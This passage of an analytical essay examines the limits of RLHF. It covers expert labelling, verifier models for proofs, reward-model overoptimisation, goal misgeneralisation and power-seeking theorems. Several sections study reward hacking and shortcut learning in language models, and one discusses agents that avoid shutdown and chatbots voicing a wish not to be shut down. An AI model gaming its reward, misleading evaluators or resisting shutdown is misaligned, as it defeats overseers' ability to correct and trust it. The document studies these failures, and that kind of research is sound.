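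However, experts need not produce as many labels as lay raters if their labels are more accurate. When lay raters share a misconception, 417 good labels may be more useful than 100,000 bad ones. Expert labeling is harder to compare with debate. In the 2026 experiment described in the previous section, human judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate, which leaves experts plenty of room to do better. A fair test would have experts and debate judges assess the same questions at the same cost.

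Greater efficiency would not abolish the trade-off, but the trade-off stops mattering much once an affordable combination is good enough for the task.

Developers also have to send each question to the right expert. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, model this by letting a rater's reliability $\beta$ depend on the question:

$$P(\text{rater picks the better option})=\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$$

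Here $\Delta r$ is the true difference in quality between the better option and the worse one. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in RLHF's objective. If $\Delta r=2$, a rater with $\beta=1$ picks the better option 88% of the time, while a rater with $\beta=0.1$ picks it 55% of the time.

Researchers trained simulated agents on feedback from four artificial raters with different specialities. Sending each question to the most reliable rater instead of a random one raised the average reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task. On a pole-balancing task it rose from 396 to 756, but results there varied widely between runs. With real people, the algorithm would have to work out who was reliable, which they found challenging in preliminary work.

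Their model treats ignorance as random noise, so it may understate how hard experts are to replace. In the model, a majority vote of about 140 independent raters with $\beta=0.1$ would match a single rater with $\beta=1$, but this would not hold if the raters shared a misconception.

### Teaching a model to apply an expert's standards

Developers can get more from expert labour by having a model learn from it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ten months after DeepSeek had explained why it avoided learned reward models for reasoning. Returning to learned reward models made sense because an answer key cannot grade a proof.

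The team wrote a rubric that gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs, and a model called the verifier learned to predict their scores. The verifier then supplied the rewards for a model that wrote proofs. The experts scored whole proofs instead of labelling each step, but they had to judge the reasoning to apply the rubric.

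The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing flaws to justify it. The team therefore also had experts grade the verifier's critiques, and trained another model to do the same. When that model's grades were added to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the critiques, as measured by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Over successive rounds, people did less of the labelling. At first, experts scored proofs directly, which fits even the narrow definition. Later they reviewed possible flaws that the verifier had found, which fits the overseer definition. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the experts, so the new labels were AI feedback. The project moved through all three definitions, and its training algorithm did not change at either transition.

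The automatic procedure gives a proof full marks if repeated analyses find no valid flaw. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of 64 will find it about 96% of the time. But if the verifier cannot detect that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it, and the flawed proof will enter the training data with full marks. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, which is reassuring only about flaws that experts can see.

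Rubrics are also useful outside mathematics. A specialist could write down what a good medical answer must contain, and a model could check thousands of answers against the list. Because the specialist would set the standard and the model would judge the outputs, this too is AI feedback, much like training with a constitution. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout such training infeasible. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 points in training using the same rubrics as their model judge, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the model applied the rubrics much as they did, but the comparison could not show whether the rubrics left out something important.

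### Where experts reach their limit

Experts can often judge work they could not have produced. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90, and mathematicians could still grade its proofs. For such proofs, the survey's claim that people cannot judge difficult tasks well is too strong, and the early rounds of the DeepSeekMath-V2 project are a counterexample under every definition of RLHF.

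But Shao and colleagues also found that manual labelling took longer as problems got harder and errors subtler. At some point the budget runs out, even though an expert with enough time could still find the error. More efficient training would let the same budget cover harder problems.

Other failures can't be fixed with more time. A question may fall between specialities, so that no available rater is reliable on it, a case Daniels-Koch and Freedman include in their model. The experts may also lack a settled standard. The safety researchers who judged proposals for *TASTE*, for instance, often disagreed before discussing them. Some errors arise only from a combination of steps. If a model makes 200 changes to a program, a competent reviewer may find each one harmless and label every step positive, even though together the changes open a security hole.

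Process supervision and expert raters therefore extend RLHF to tasks whose parts an affordable specialist can check, as long as someone also understands how the parts fit together. If no specialist can understand a model's work, the developer has nobody better to hire. The limitation is then fundamental under both the narrow and the overseer definitions, unless AI assistance can make the work checkable.

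## Sorting the ten fundamental limits by the assumption each one depends on

Suppose no mathematician can follow a certain kind of proof. Training on unaided mathematicians' judgments of such proofs will go wrong, whether or not anyone calls it RLHF, because the mathematicians can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one. We can state the assumption a limitation depends on and check whether it holds for a proposed method, without settling the definition of RLHF. Here the assumption is that the labels come from unaided human judgment. It holds for DPO, which learns from the same judgments, but not for a program that checks formal proofs, which needs nobody's judgment.

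Casper and colleagues separate problems that are rather specific to RLHF from problems of machine learning and AI alignment in general. The compendium on the Effective Altruism Forum groups problems by type and sets apart several that no technique for language models had solved. The table below lists the condition that produces each problem and whether that condition still holds when a developer changes the method. Neither earlier scheme includes this, so the verdicts in the table are not taken from them.

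### Ten limitations and their assumptions

In the table, a limitation is "fundamental" if an argument shows that it applies to every procedure the definition admits, "tractable" if at least one such procedure has overcome it, and "undecided" if neither is true. Overcoming a limitation means solving it completely, which seems to be the survey's standard, but only the problem as worded has to be solved. For example, if the limitation is that people judge difficult tasks poorly, people who judge them well have overcome it, even if they make occasional mistakes.

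| Limitation | Assumption that produces it | Narrow | Overseer | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge difficult tasks poorly | No affordable person can check the work unaided | Fundamental | Undecided | Undecided |
| Evaluators can be misled | The reward follows the approval of a fallible judge | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fundamental |
| Better feedback data costs more | Good labels take skilled people's time, and the budget is finite | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fundamental |
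| Richer feedback is less efficient | Each further detail takes the evaluator more effort | Fundamental | Undecided | Tractable for scores |
| A reward function represents one person's values poorly | Training reduces what a person wants to one number per answer | Fundamental | Undecided | Undecided |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | One system must serve groups that want incompatible things | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fundamental |
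| Reward models generalise badly from correct labels | A finite set of labels has to settle the score of every possible answer | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fundamental |
| Imperfect rewards lead to reward hacking | Training maximises a score that sometimes differs from the true value | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fundamental |
| Policies fail in deployment | A finite set of situations has to settle behaviour in all others | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fundamental |
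| Optimal agents tend to seek power | The policy is close to optimal for a long-term goal that power would serve | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The status changes in three rows. On a strict reading, the narrow definition allows only unaided raters, so it has no remedy for work that none of them can check. The overseer definition also allows AI critics and debate, and the family definition allows AI judges. Any of these might make the work checkable, but people who heard debates in the 2026 experiment were right only about 61% of the time, and the best AI judge agreed with experts on 60% of pairs of safety proposals. The assumption that no unaided rater can check the work is false for competition proofs, which specialists can check, so the limitation does not arise there under any of the definitions.

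Richer feedback takes people more effort, but an AI judge can score answers as easily as it can choose between them. The survey's example of options A and B lacked such scores. Under the overseer definition, a critic could draft detailed feedback for a person to approve. It is an open question whether this would save effort without leading the overseer to approve drafts without properly checking them.

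Only the narrow definition requires a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Liu and colleagues describe objectives that work directly with preferences between answers, but nobody has shown that such an objective fully represents a person's values. The survey's other reason for this limitation, that no model captures context perfectly, concerns learning from finite data, so it belongs with the rows on generalisation.

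The other seven rows have the same status under all three definitions. The previous section covered one of them, the trade-off between cost and quality. Misled judges and badly generalising reward models both produce imperfect scores, so the evidence on reward hacking is also relevant to these two limits. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy has to extrapolate instead. The remaining four rows need more discussion.

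The same questions apply to methods outside all three definitions. Training with verifiable rewards, for example, removes the fallible judge but keeps the assumptions that reward hacking and failure in deployment depend on.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises against an imperfect reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one, treating its "gold" score as the true reward.

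The true reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. In slightly changed notation, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how much optimisation helps at first, and $b$ describes how quickly it starts to make results worse. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

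For best-of-$N$ sampling, $d^2=\ln N-(N-1)/N$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the formula gives:

| Answers generated ($N$) | Distance $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, is then about as good as picking the highest-scoring of four. The reward model's score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. With reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

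Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. If a score were the true value plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, half of any increase in the score would be real, and the true reward would never decline. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* similarly treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true reward, noise and biases, such as favoring long answers.

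Larger reward models and more data both helped in the 2022 experiments. The penalty for moving away from the initial policy did no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh labels. If a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term:

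$$b\,d\,\ln k$$

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, provided the constants stay the same from round to round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work in which retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that leave out the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Although DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, the model still gets worse when it moves too far from the reference policy.

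Using AI judges doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model grade medical answers against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. The score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The team then left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step so that no criterion was a permanent target, which limited the fall to between 16 and 18 points.

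A better judge helps more, but only with errors in applying the rubric, not with what the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at rubric criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and asked three frontier models whether the answers met them. With a weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and results on an independent medical benchmark were still improving when training ended. However, judges assessing the answers without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

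Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They had the policy write answers given the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the three frontier models' scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

More labels also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the divergence, the gain in true reward satisfies

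$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p=1$ and $K$ is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, the best true reward grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, although a plain logarithm often fitted almost as well.

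The proof does not depend on who labels the comparisons or how the developer uses them, so it covers narrow RLHF, DPO and AI feedback. It assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, so it doesn't cover collecting new labels on an improved policy's outputs. It therefore limits what a fixed dataset can achieve, but doesn't show that reward hacking must be severe.

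### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

A policy can also fail when the rewards are correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an imperfect proxy for what they want, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training data.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so every reward was correct. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin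 and ran to the end.

Collecting the coin and running to the right had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the rewards did not favour either goal. The agent learned the one that was apparently easier. Its skills carried over to the new levels, which is why the researchers consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence.

More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins at varying places in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tested, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese it was meant to find had appeared across quite a large area. These researchers also already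 knew which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to search automatically for levels that expose the problem, by favouring those on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

The same thing happens to language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to multiple-choice mathematics problems in which option A was always correct. When they shuffled the options afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut. Further training with shuffled options corrected many of the models, but two runs of a small Qwen model still chose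 A for about 84% of questions on other subjects.

Goal misgeneralisation also limits how much good labels can help with difficult tasks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model trained on labels that are always correct might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. These labels are the same whenever the engineer is right. A developer might therefore train only on programs that engineers can check perfectly and still not know what the model will do with a program that would fool them.

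This argument does not depend on the source of the labels, so the limitation has the same status in every column. The argument shows that correct rewards alone cannot guarantee that a model learns the intended goal, but not that a model will usually learn a wrong one.

### Groups that want incompatible things

When two groups disagree about an answer, training favours the majority, as in the 60–40 example in the second section. If both answers were scored equally, a chatbot that started out balanced would still disappoint each group half the time. More accurate labels would not help, because the labels already record the disagreement accurately.

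With three answers, a single reward function may be unable to represent even what majorities want. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward function that agreed with all three majorities would need

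$$r_A>r_B>r_C>r_A$$

which is impossible. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison will give all three answers the same score, and so predict an even split where people actually divide two to one.

An AI judge also has to rank the answers, and whoever writes its principles influences whose ranking it applies. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) criticises developers who let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The answer to a contested question then depends on which crowdworkers the company happened to hire.

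Several reward functions can do better than one. Liu and colleagues describe personalised reward models, which use information about each rater and can score the same answer differently for different people. The developer needs some information about who made each comparison, because comparisons alone can't identify a mixture of reward functions, according to a proof that Casper and colleagues cite. Liu and colleagues add that developers must also decide, before fitting anything, whether to estimate an average, a subgroup's values, each individual's values or some robust compromise.

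Personalisation works for matters such as tone, which can differ for each user. But whether a chatbot will write insulting jokes about a religion also affects people other than the user who asks for them. If one rule has to apply to everybody, some group will not get the rule it wants, whatever the training method.

### What the theorems about power assume

Casper and colleagues cite several theoretical papers for the claim that optimal agents tend to seek power. The best-known results, by Turner and colleagues, concern optimal policies in simplified environments. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among nine others. If we draw the rewards for all ten outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so carrying on is optimal with probability 9/10. The theorems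 generalise this reasoning to environments in which some actions leave more outcomes available than others.

The argument requires an agent that acts optimally and looks far enough ahead for its options to matter. It also requires the reward to be typical of the possible ones. But developers choose the reward, and can make it highest for shutting down on request.

Language models trained with RLHF only partly meet these assumptions. As Liu and colleagues note, many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate problem, so an answer cannot affect later rewards. The survey's example of a chatbot that influences users in order to avoid challenging conversations requires a reward that depends on several turns. A model trained to complete long tasks with software tools comes closer to what the theorems describe.

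The penalty for leaving the reference policy also keeps a model from acting optimally for the reward alone. Suppose the reference policy shuts down on request 99% of the time, and the reward for carrying on is one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the solution from the first section gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{carry on})}{\pi^*(\text{shut down})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{1/\beta}\approx 0.027$$

so the trained policy carries on only 2.7% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ it does so 99.6% of the time. A strong penalty can therefore preserve good behaviour that the reward would undermine, while a weak one may not.

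Later theorems need weaker assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with the condition that, roughly, changing a system's goal readily changes what it does. Krakovna and Kramar considered agents that learn some goal consistent with their training rewards and then face a choice about shutdown in a new situation. This connects power-seeking with CoinRun, since rewarding a model for shutting down in training doesn't determine what it will do elsewhere.

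The survey also mentions deployed chatbots that expressed a wish not to be shut down. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce such a sentence without planning to act on it. The survey's claim about *optimal* agents is probably right under the theorems' conditions. Whether it applies to trained language models is unresolved, and changing the definition of RLHF would not resolve it.

### Objections, and a minimum report

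An assumption can be stated broadly, as in "the evaluator is imperfect," which is true of every judge, or narrowly, as in "the evaluator is one of 40 contractors with these instructions," which is true of a single training run. Choosing how broadly to state an assumption looks much like choosing how broadly to define RLHF.

This objection is fair, and sorting by assumption still involves some choice. But unlike a definition, an assumption can be tested. If a critic says that no affordable specialist can find the gaps in certain proofs, a developer can test specialists on proofs with planted gaps. "The evaluator is imperfect" isn't a useful assumption because no such test could disprove it.

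Some of the table's verdicts follow trivially from their assumptions. If nobody can check the work unaided, training on unaided judgments of it will fail. The remaining dispute is whether anybody can check the work unaided, which is the question that matters to a developer.

Real systems also mix several kinds of feedback, as Constitutional AI did, so an assumption may hold for one part of the training and not for another. A developer can state the assumption separately for each source of feedback, but when one reward model learns from all of them, the assumption has to be stated for that model as a whole.

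Finally, practitioners need a short name for a training method, and "RLHF" is adequate for saying roughly what a team did. The method's assumptions need listing only when someone claims that a limitation is fundamental, because others may abandon the method, or trust its replacement, based on that claim. Casper and colleagues' list of details that companies should disclose is a precedent, although it covers training runs and not claims about what a method can never do.

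A minimum report for such a claim would state the procedures it covers, the assumption from which the limitation follows, and the standard of success. Here are two invented examples:

| Item | Difficult tasks | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Specialists compare forty-page proofs without AI help, for up to four hours a pair | Developers fit a reward model to a fixed set of 300,000 comparisons and train a policy against it |
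| Assumption | No specialist can find most of the gaps in that time | The reward model overrates some answers that the policy can produce |
| Standard of success | At least 95% of labels are correct on proofs with planted gaps | True reward never falls, however long training continues |

If specialists find most of the gaps, the claim about difficult tasks is no longer supported. If they succeed only with an AI critic, the claim still holds for unaided specialists, and the developer has learned how to avoid the limitation. Someone who needs only 80% of labels to be correct is applying a different standard and may find the same procedure good enough.

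The claim about reward hacking would still hold if the labels came from an AI, because the procedure does not specify who makes the comparisons. It might not hold under a looser standard, because a developer who can detect the peak in true reward and stop there may accept the method even though true reward would have fallen later.
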